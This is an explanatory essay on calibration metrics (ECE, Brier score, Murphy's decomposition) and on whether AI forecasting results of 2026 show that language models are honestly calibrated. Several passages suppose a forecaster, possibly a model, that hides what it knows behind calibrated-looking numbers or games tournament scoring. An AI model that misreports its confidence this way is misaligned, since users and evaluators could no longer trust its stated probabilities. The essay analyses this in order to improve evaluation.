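# Whether calibration on forecasting questions shows that a language model is honestly calibrated in general

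## The inference from good forecasts to honest confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. One remedy is to ask a model for a probability with each answer and compare many of these probabilities with what turns out to be true. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Much of this testing now uses questions about future events such as elections, prices and temperatures. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting such events about as accurately as very good human forecasters.

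A chatbot that gives sensible odds on next month's oil price may also give sensible odds on a drug interaction and avoid expressing more confidence than it has. But that inference depends on several claims that need separate support, and some of them have little to do with forecasting.

### Forecasting questions as a test

A forecasting question asks about a future event and specifies in advance the date and the rule for settling the answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* discusses examples such as "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" In June, a forecaster might answer 35%. After July ends, someone checks the climate records, the question "resolves" Yes or No, and the forecast is scored.

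Such questions suit language models because they are about events after the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data is supposed to contain nothing. A confident correct answer about who won the 1998 World Cup may show only that the result was in the training text, but no text from early 2026 contains the July temperature. The model therefore can't have memorized the outcome, as long as the question is really open when the model answers it. Testers sometimes replay past events instead, and then news of the outcome can leak in through a search engine. Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, says that with such questions "there is nothing to memorize and nothing to look up". The second claim is too strong, because anybody can look up the June temperatures and, for many questions, a betting market's current price for the same event, even though nobody can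 look up the outcome.

Forecasting questions are also attractive because no human rater decides who was right. Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of people who compare answers, and a person may prefer an assured answer to a correct one. Checking a forecast against a temperature record avoids that problem. Somebody still has to write the rule for settling the question, though, and people exploit loose wording. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes the gaming of resolution criteria among its complaints about prediction markets.

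### Calibration, accuracy and two scores

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated probability and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a score of zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower Brier score is better.

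Suppose there are ten questions. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the last five. Three forecasters answer all ten:

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on the first five, 20% on the last five | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% on the first five, 5% on the last five | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The forecaster in the top row misses by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so the Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the answers are useless because they give no information about which events are more likely. The overconfident forecaster has the worst calibration of the three but still gets a better Brier score than the 50% forecaster, because the overconfident answers separate the events that happen from those that don't. This ability is called discrimination. The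 Brier score combines it with calibration, though a decomposition by Allan Murphy separates the two exactly. When a system's Brier score improves, its calibration may therefore have improved, stayed the same or worsened.

The Brier score also has a property that makes forecasting look like a test of honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately holds probability q and reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is the penalty for reporting a probability other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to report sincerely. The algebra does not establish whether a language model is such a forecaster, which depends on the model and its training.

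### Calibrated, truthful, honest

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes, with the confidence one has, whether or not the belief is true. Calibration is different from both, and a yes-or-no quiz is enough to show the differences among the three.

A quiz contestant who knows every answer could deliberately get half the questions wrong and say she is 50% sure of every answer she gives. Her calibration would be perfect because half her answers would be right, but she would believe neither the wrong answers nor the 50%.

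In the next round she answers every question correctly but claims to be only 60% sure, perhaps so that her opponent will keep betting against her. She is accurate but badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4 (100% correct minus 60% stated), and she is hiding how sure she is. Her opponent learned the subject from a terrible textbook. He gets most answers wrong but says he is 95% sure, and he really is that sure, so he is honest despite being inaccurate and badly calibrated.

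Her first round is the worrying one. Somebody who knows nothing could toss a coin for each answer and say "50%" because that is exactly how sure he is. He would be honest and calibrated, while she is lying about half the time. If they happened to get the same number of answers right, their calibration records would be identical, and no calibration score computed from those records could show which of them was lying. Their Brier scores would also be the same, at 0.25. To tell them apart, we would need evidence about what she knows from a source other than the numbers she announced.

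That evidence is harder to get for a language model, because it is not obvious what the model's "real" confidence would be. Researchers try to estimate it from the model's internal activations, or from how much its answers vary when they repeat a question. Such an estimate is an internal probability, as opposed to the stated probability in the model's answer.

### Five steps that can each fail

Take a system with an excellent record on a year's forecasting questions. Someone concludes that a chatbot built on the same model deserves trust when it tells a user that it is 90% sure about a point of tax law. Spelled out, the reasoning needs all of the following:

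1. The good score reflects real calibration.
2. The calibration belongs to the model and not to its scaffolding, meaning everything around the model that helps to produce the forecast: search, supplied documents, prompts, the averaging of several runs, later adjustment of the number.
3. The number that the model writes is the number that it holds.
4. The trait extends from world events to other subjects, tax law included.
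5. Calibrated confidence goes with honest assertion.

If any step fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. The chatbot might be well calibrated on tax law for some unrelated reason. Even someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all five hold at only about 33%.

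The steps also fail for different reasons, so evidence for one may not support the next. A program that copies its forecasts from betting-market prices is well calibrated if the market is, and a large enough sample of resolved questions would confirm it. But its calibration comes from the market, so it would disappear on a tax question, for which there is no market. Similarly, an engineer might fit a formula that pulls a model's overly extreme raw answers toward 50%. The system's output is then calibrated, but someone who uses the model without the formula gets the extreme answers.

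Skill at one kind of forecasting question may not carry over to another. An ordinary question asks whether the Democrats will win the next election, while a conditional one asks how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasting, tested the AI systems of 2025 on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these. The finding is about overall skill rather than calibration specifically. Experts whom the blog consulted expected gradual improvement and would not guess whether AI systems had yet passed the average smart human at the task. Still, if performance drops when a question about politics becomes conditional, it would be rash to assume that calibration carries over to subjects much further from forecasting, such as pharmacology or a model's claims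 about its own work.

The step from good forecasts to honest assertion is different in kind, because forecasts are unusual statements. A forecasting question requires a number, and the user normally hasn't said what they want it to be. Most of a chatbot's assertions include no number, and the user often hopes for a particular answer, such as that their code works or their business plan is sound. A model could give well-calibrated probabilities when asked for them and still, in its ordinary answers, state without qualification claims it would have rated at 40%.

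### AI and human forecasters in late 2026

The human benchmark in this field is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues measured discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that will not. They found that superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

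In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing the two. ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41 in a test whose null hypothesis is equal accuracy). So are two entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

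A high p-value here means only that the data do not show a difference. The institute acknowledges that the comparison is uncertain, since the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024 and their current standing is a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026.

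Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objects that some of the market questions don't require much judgment. One of its examples is the question about the warmest July, which ForecastBench counts as a market question even though climate records settle it. The company also complains that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. That complaint is fair, and it matters here because a good score from a system that aggregates market prices could reflect the market's calibration rather than the model's.

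Two months later an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reports, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* confirms that AI models took the top two places. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the tournament covers only about four months. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says a season has only about fifty questions and stresses the role of luck. He was writing in July about an earlier Cup, in which humans took the top two places and an AI came third, and he called the result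 a statistical dead heat. The same caution applies to the AI win.

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series that sets a team of bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a margin that chance could easily produce (two-sided p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, these points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A deficit of 0.26 therefore means that the bots typically gave that outcome about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms, compared with about 18% less in mid-2025. Individually, the best humans keep a small edge, since four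 of the ten professionals beat every bot.

None of these headline results measures calibration. ForecastBench compares accuracy, the Cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, and FutureEval awards points by comparing the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. Like the overconfident forecaster in the table, a system can do well on accuracy through discrimination while its probabilities remain somewhat off. Very bad calibration would lower any of these scores, so good results are still some evidence of calibration. Betting profits are weaker evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September, according to the Hindustan Times, but it bets on questions where its AI disagrees with the market, so its profit is little evidence about the probabilities it would give on other questions.

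When a forecasting system is well calibrated, the calibration may not be a property of any single model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final number. Mantic, a British start-up, feeds its system paywalled data. Some developers combine models from different companies and have them debate.

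The September Cup result suggests, however, that much of the skill comes from language models that anyone can rent. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars, by his own reckoning, and beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised forecasting systems by only about six months. But that estimate is about forecasting performance, and a general model may do its own searching when it forecasts. Measuring how well calibrated the same model is when using only its weights would take a different experiment.

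## What a good calibration score does and does not establish

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models only the wording of questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no search results, documents or prices. On about 1,500 questions, nearly all of which resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193. That score alone doesn't show whether the model was well calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster who knows little could get the same score as an overconfident forecaster who knows a lot.

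### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy's decomposition separates those two cases. Sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability. In bin k there are n_k forecasts with stated probability p_k, and a share f_k of the events happen. Over all N questions the share is f. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ n_k (p_k − f_k)² / N
- discrimination = Σ n_k (f_k − f)² / N
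- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Calibration error is similar to the ECE, but it averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Discrimination is large when events happen much more often in some bins than in others. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen. The equation is exact when the forecasts within each bin are all equal, and otherwise approximate.

The decomposition follows from the error within each bin. If the forecast in bin k is p_k and a fraction f_k of the events happen, the average squared error is (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). The first term is the calibration gap. The second is the variation among outcomes within the bin, which no choice of p_k can reduce. If f is the fraction of all events that happen, the second term averaged over the bins equals the total variation f(1 − f) minus the variation between bins, which is the discrimination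 term.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% on 60 (6 happen), 60% on 40 (24 happen) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 2% on B's 60, 80% on B's 40 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.170 |

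Forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated on the same 100 questions. A gives every question 30%, and may not have read any of them, since A only needs to know that about 30% of such questions resolve Yes. B gives some questions 10% and the rest 60%. C sorts the questions exactly as B does but gives more extreme forecasts, 2% and 80%. If we replace every 2% with 10% and every 80% with 60%, C's forecasts become B's. Engineers make similar corrections when they adjust a system's output to fit its past results. This kind of correction doesn't help A, because replacing 30% with another number would still give all 100 questions the same forecast.

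Foster and Hart (2026) state this in general terms in *Proper Calibeating*. Their "refinement score" is the variation left within the bins, which is 0.15 for both B and C. This is the best Brier score achievable by relabelling the bins, and the same relabelling is best under every other proper scoring rule.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that discrimination in Murphy's sense does not depend on the direction of the forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, but also the maximum discrimination, 0.21 on these questions, because the forecasts contain all the information needed to be right.

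For Claude Opus on the newer questions, Li and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.012, discrimination of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.215. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the stated probabilities typically missed the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points. Discrimination removed only about a sixth of the uncertainty, while B removes more than a quarter. Even perfect relabelling would have improved the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181, so the model's main weakness was that it couldn't tell the events apart very well. (The study's models are older than the best systems of late 2026.)

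The researchers also tested questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, whose outcomes the training data could contain. The Brier score on these was 0.207, worse than on the newer questions. This difference doesn't show that the model was better at forecasting than at recall, because its discrimination was worse on the newer questions (0.034 against 0.048). Their Brier score was better because the calibration error was 0.011 lower and the questions themselves had less uncertainty, by 0.018.

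The study includes its own version of A, a constant forecast equal to the share of Yes outcomes, which scored 0.216. Qwen2.5 32B, a smaller open model, scored 0.210, which is not a statistically clear improvement over a forecast that ignores the questions.

The decomposition can also be used to compare a forecaster with a market. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, splits an agent's lead over the market price into a gain in discrimination and a gain in calibration.

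### Calibration without knowledge

A calibration score can favour the less useful of two forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of predicting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts does, so the informed forecaster has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.01 instead of zero. Yet the informed forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

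This is partly an effect of having only one conclave. The 10% bin contains five front-runners and at most one winner, so its winning rate must be 20% or 0%, even if 10% was the right probability for each of them. Over many conclaves in which the front-runners win half the time, the rate would approach 10%. The forecaster who says 1% about everybody would still be calibrated too, but those forecasts still wouldn't help anyone predict who the next pope will be.

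A and the 1% forecaster at least know the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. Their forecaster knows no meteorology. Each day he states a chance of rain and then sees whether it rains. His opponent, "Nature", may choose any sequence of wet and dry days. If he follows a fixed rule, Nature can beat him by sending rain whenever he says less than 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise, so that every forecast misses by at least 50 points. But if he randomises his forecasts so that Nature can't anticipate the next one, he can bring his calibration error as close to zero as he likes in the long run, whatever sequence Nature chooses.

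Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), proves a version of this by treating forecasting as a game. The forecaster chooses from a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and his loss is his calibration error. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy, which may be random, first. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain on each day given the days so far and round it to the nearest point on the grid, which keeps his error tiny over a long run. The minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference who announces first when both players may randomise and one's loss is the other's gain. So the forecaster must also have a random strategy that he could announce first and that would keep his expected error tiny against every sequence.

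Stricter tests of calibration don't solve the problem. Suppose two wet days always alternate with two dry ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, although rain is certain after two dry days. A tester could also check the days that follow two dry ones, but according to Foster and Vohra's survey, an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks. Alvaro Sandroni proved more generally that if a test ends after finitely many days and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some ignorant forecaster can pass it too. Doing so may take an implausible amount of computation, since one known test requires the ignorant forecaster to factor large numbers. Foster and Hart (2023) take the 1998 theorem to cast doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

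However, the theorem requires feedback after every forecast, which is an important limitation for language models. Convergence is also slow. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) show that the error of these randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. They also show that this rate is the best possible in general.

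A model that answers 100 questions in one batch gets no feedback until it has finished. Its average answer can't be right both if all the events happen and if none do, so no method can guarantee calibration on a batch. If the answers are well calibrated anyway, then, luck aside, they reflect some information about the events, even if only the base rate.

A developer can restore the feedback by refitting the output as questions resolve. Foster and Hart describe a simple way to do this in their work on "calibeating". Whenever C forecasts 80%, an onlooker announces the share of C's earlier 80% forecasts that came true. In the long run, the onlooker's Brier score is at least as good as C's refinement score, even though the onlooker knows nothing about the events beyond what C's forecasts reveal.

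### Expecting to be calibrated

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities obey the laws of probability and she revises them by those laws as outcomes come in. When she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, she believes that is the chance given everything she has seen, so she is certain that her errors will average out in the long run.

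A coherent forecaster is certain that she will be well calibrated, even if her assumptions about the weather are terrible. Dawid thought that his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence, since such a forecaster can't take seriously the possibility that she will turn out to be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) then showed that no set of starting beliefs guarantees calibration on every sequence. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* returns to the question of whether her certainty is rational.

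Dawid's forecaster is certain that it is calibrated but may be wrong, so a forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is poor evidence that it is calibrated. Calibration is also poor evidence of expertise, because Foster and Vohra's forecaster will be calibrated even if it knows nothing.

Dawid's forecaster also sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, a coherent and sincere forecaster can be sure she will look badly calibrated. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the same election and she gives each 50%. She knows that either all the events will happen or none will, so her ECE will be 0.5 whoever wins.

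### Sincere answers and winning answers

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she holds. Any other answer worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between that probability and her answer. The ECE provides no such incentive, so B could answer 30% to every question and keep a perfect ECE while ignoring everything it knows about the individual questions.

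Even the Brier score gives only a small penalty for small errors in probability. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates that an answer 10 percentage points from the true probability adds 0.01 to the penalty on average. If every event has a true chance of 50%, someone who always says 60% will beat someone who always says 50% in about 16% of contests with 100 questions and about 2% of contests with 400.

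Forecasters lose the incentive to give sincere probabilities when only the winner gets a prize. MacKay, whose mathematics department runs prediction tournaments for football championships, explains that a player in second or third place near the end should stop giving them, because an ordinary good score won't overtake the leader. A player who believes that Brazil has a 55% chance might as well say 100%. The leader is tempted to be too cautious. When MacKay was ahead with a few games to go in 2010, he gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He won by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes that he was probably lucky.

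Such gambles are most effective when many questions share a cause, as Paleka and colleagues show with a toy model. A hidden fair coin decides whether a second coin will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time over many tosses. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so a sincere forecaster gives every toss a 50% chance of heads. One gambler says 67% throughout and another says 33%. The score for each toss is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, and higher is better. The sincere forecaster averages −0.69 a toss either way. The gambler who guessed right about the hidden coin averages −0.64, and the other −0.87. Each gambler's expected score is therefore about −0.75, worse than the sincere forecaster's. But with enough tosses, one of the gamblers almost always wins the contest.

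Using a calibration score would make this problem worse. If the second coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, the gambler who said 67% has an ECE near zero, while the sincere forecaster has an ECE of about 0.17.

If a contest held before the 2024 presidential election asked about American politics in 2025, the answers would depend on who won. A sincere forecaster would average over both possible winners, while a gambler would pick one and answer every question accordingly. The winner of a 2022 contest among human forecasters admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do anything similar, since their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. But even without such a strategy, the top model among many may owe its place to overconfidence that happened to favour the right outcomes.

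### Sampling error in the ECE

Chance affects the ECE even when the questions are independent. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster who spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten bins, at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. With only ten questions in each bin, the share of events that happen will usually miss the stated probability by several points. The ECE averages the sizes of these misses, so a miss upward in one bin can't cancel a miss downward in another. Her expected scores are roughly these:

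| Questions | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, ten bins |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 is a clear sign of miscalibration on 10,000 questions but no sign of it on 100. A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions, which is far too few for the ECE to show much.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. With five bins, the perfect forecaster's expected ECE on 100 questions drops to about 0.07. However, putting all of C's forecasts into a single bin lowers C's ECE from 0.128 to 0.032, because the answers that are too high partly cancel the ones that are too low. The boundary between two bins can also change the ECE. If the lowest bin in the conclave example runs from 0% up to and including 10%, all 100 cardinals fall into it. The informed forecaster's average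 answer is then 0.975% against an observed frequency of 1%, so the ECE falls from 0.01 to 0.00025.

Correlated questions add more noise. If the outcomes of the ten questions in each of the perfect forecaster's bins have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, her expected ECE on 100 questions rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. If all ten questions in each bin resolve the same way, it rises to about 0.34.

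Real question sets contain large groups of related questions. In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict and followed two templates, according to a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Another 509 were about whether a particular share price would be higher on a later date, and a general fall in the stock market would make No more likely for many of them at once. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, estimate the margin of error for their ForecastBench scores with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples groups of questions instead of single ones.

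The Claude Opus result meets these standards reasonably well. With ten bins and 1,500 independent questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster a calibration error of about 0.001, far below the measured 0.012. So the miscalibration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Li and colleagues give a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.021, which corresponds to a typical gap of 8 to 14 percentage points. When they compare models, they resample individual markets, which treats the questions as independent. If they computed this interval the same way, it could be too narrow.

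### Calibration reported together with discrimination

A system with both good calibration and good discrimination on a large and varied batch of open questions must have had information about individual events, and its probabilities must have roughly matched the strength of that information. A constant base-rate forecast can be calibrated, but it has no discrimination, and Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster needs feedback on earlier outcomes, which a batch doesn't provide. The information could have come from the model's weights, from a news search or from somebody else's forecast.

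Poor calibration can be corrected in a forecaster with good discrimination, such as C, as long as future questions resemble past ones. A forecaster with good calibration but almost no discrimination isn't dishonest, but its forecasts are of little use to someone with one particular question.

The two scores also give only a lower limit on what a forecaster knows. Somebody who knew all 100 outcomes in advance could hide that knowledge, as the quiz contestant did by claiming to be 50% sure, and reproduce B's record exactly. She would say 10% for 54 events she knew wouldn't happen and 6 she knew would, and 60% for the other 40. Her Brier score would be 0.15 instead of 0, but she would have perfect calibration and respectable discrimination even though none of her forecasts matched what she believed.

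## How retrieval and post-processing shape the probability

In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus saw only the wording of each question. The leading forecasting systems also use a search engine, repeated attempts and often a formula that adjusts the result, so their scores don't measure the model alone. Some of these additions improve discrimination, some improve calibration, and some can make calibration worse.

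### From question to forecast

Cassi's system generates sub-questions, runs searches, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and uses a final model to set the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's outline of the system includes no scores for the individual steps, so evidence about each step's effect must come from other systems.

A forecaster might usefully split the Metaculus Cup's hantavirus question into sub-questions, such as how many cases doctors have confirmed outside the ship and how easily the virus passes between people. Searching for the answers can turn up facts that set this outbreak apart from others, which helps discrimination. But splitting a question can damage calibration. If an event requires four stages and a forecaster gives each stage 80%, multiplying gives 41%, which is correct only if each 80% assumes that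 the earlier stages have succeeded. If each 80% instead ignores the earlier stages, and the stages always succeed or fail together, the right answer is 80%.

Search supplies news that the model's weights can't contain, so it too should mainly improve discrimination. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) test the search component of a system from the investment firm Bridgewater without the later adjustments. On ForecastBench questions, the Brier score was 0.123 without search. It barely improved, to 0.122, when the model had to write three queries in advance and used the weaker of two search services. It improved to 0.114 when the model could choose each query after reading the previous results and used the better service along with a news archive. Brier scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

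A recency filter meant to remove irrelevant pages can also remove an article that covers twenty years of similar outbreaks. A forecaster who sees only this week's headlines may know a lot about the current outbreak without knowing the base rate.

### News and overconfidence

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested the effect of news on four models. They used 150 prediction-platform questions from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects. Each model answered once from the question and its creation date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date. The results for two of the models were:

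| Subject | GPT-5: ECE without → with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: ECE without → with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Politics | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Sports | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Geopolitics | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| Technology | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.27 → 0.36 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 25 answers evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.2, so one model's ECE in one subject is weak evidence about its calibration. Still, both models' ECE rose by 0.07 to 0.09 in geopolitics and technology, while GPT-5's Brier score improved by 0.01 in both subjects. The questions hadn't changed, so if GPT-5's calibration did get worse, the news must have improved its discrimination enough to outweigh that.

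The figures for the other two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are harder to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, its score at that accuracy can be no worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, which it would get by giving 50% to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one. The prompt is the likely cause. Models had to answer Yes or No and give a "confidence", but the prompt doesn't specify whether that means the probability of Yes or the probability that the answer is right. One of the published examples is a No with 0.34 and another is a No with 0.85, so the models probably used both meanings. The same ambiguity could affect the numbers in the table, though they contain no outright contradiction.

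Individual errors show how retrieval can mislead a model. When asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first answered No. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it answered Yes with 65% confidence, but tariffs never reached that level. Similarly, after reading reports of record highs, it changed a correct No to a wrong Yes on whether the S&P 500 would close above 6,050 on a certain day. Another question asked when applications to MATS, a research training programme, would open. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered as if the question were about that event. In the first two cases, the model gave too much weight to relevant evidence. In the third, the error began with the search, but the model failed to notice it.

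Repetition can also inflate confidence. Suppose a system treats each article as an independent reason with a 40% chance of bringing about an event. One article gives a probability of 40%, but three give 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all three repeat the same wire report, the probability should stay at 40%. In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that removes overlapping chains of evidence before combining the rest with this formula. They report better calibration than the methods they compare it with. One of those methods, a retrieval baseline called AutoCast, had an average ECE of 0.32 on four question sets when it used the small model GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.20 when the model was asked directly. AutoCast was also less accurate, at 51% compared with 59%, so counting the same report several times was not its only problem.

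### Averaging and recalibration

Language models can give quite different probabilities when they repeat a question, and averaging the answers reduces this noise. For any set of runs:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the runs − variance of the runs

The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the runs do on average, and it helps most when they disagree. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026; the decomposition is Allan Murphy's) gives an example from its forecasting agent. The question was whether WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The runs' probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.20, so the squared error of a plain average would have been about 0.04 lower than the runs' average squared error, whatever the website did. In one run, the agent inferred that the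 site uses static maps, which would not update along with Google's, and gave this as a reason why the name might not appear.

Averaging the forecasts from several runs can make the result too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two runs each find a document that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the documents are independent evidence, together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average stays at 80%. If both runs found the same document, 80% is right. Both runs forecast 80% in either case, so the probabilities alone don't show which case applies.

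Cassi's system has a model read the forecasters' reasoning before choosing a probability, which could in principle solve this problem but could also add a new one. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to weigh the individual forecasts and produce a final one, the result was substantially less accurate than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor that looked for disagreements and ran new searches to settle them.

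Recalibration usually comes last. The most common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and then applies

new odds = c × (old odds)^b

where an engineer fits b and c to resolved questions. With c = 1 and b = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and one of 80% becomes 94%. A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50% instead. Either way, as long as b isn't zero, Platt scaling only relabels the forecasts, like the correction that turned C's forecasts into B's, so it can reduce calibration error but leaves discrimination exactly where it was.

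Only testing can show whether a system's probabilities should move toward the extremes or away from them. Alur and colleagues say language models hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%, or by stopping at 95% for a certainty because something unexpected might happen. Changing the prompt mostly failed to fix this, so their system moves the probabilities away from 50%. Liu and colleagues instead describe overconfidence as persistent and widespread. Both groups can be right about their own systems, and a formula fitted to one system would make the other's forecasts worse.

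The measured benefit of Platt scaling also varies. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, it improved one system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. It improved the scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In Kevin Murphy's tests, it made no significant difference to his full agent's score on the Brier Index. That index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

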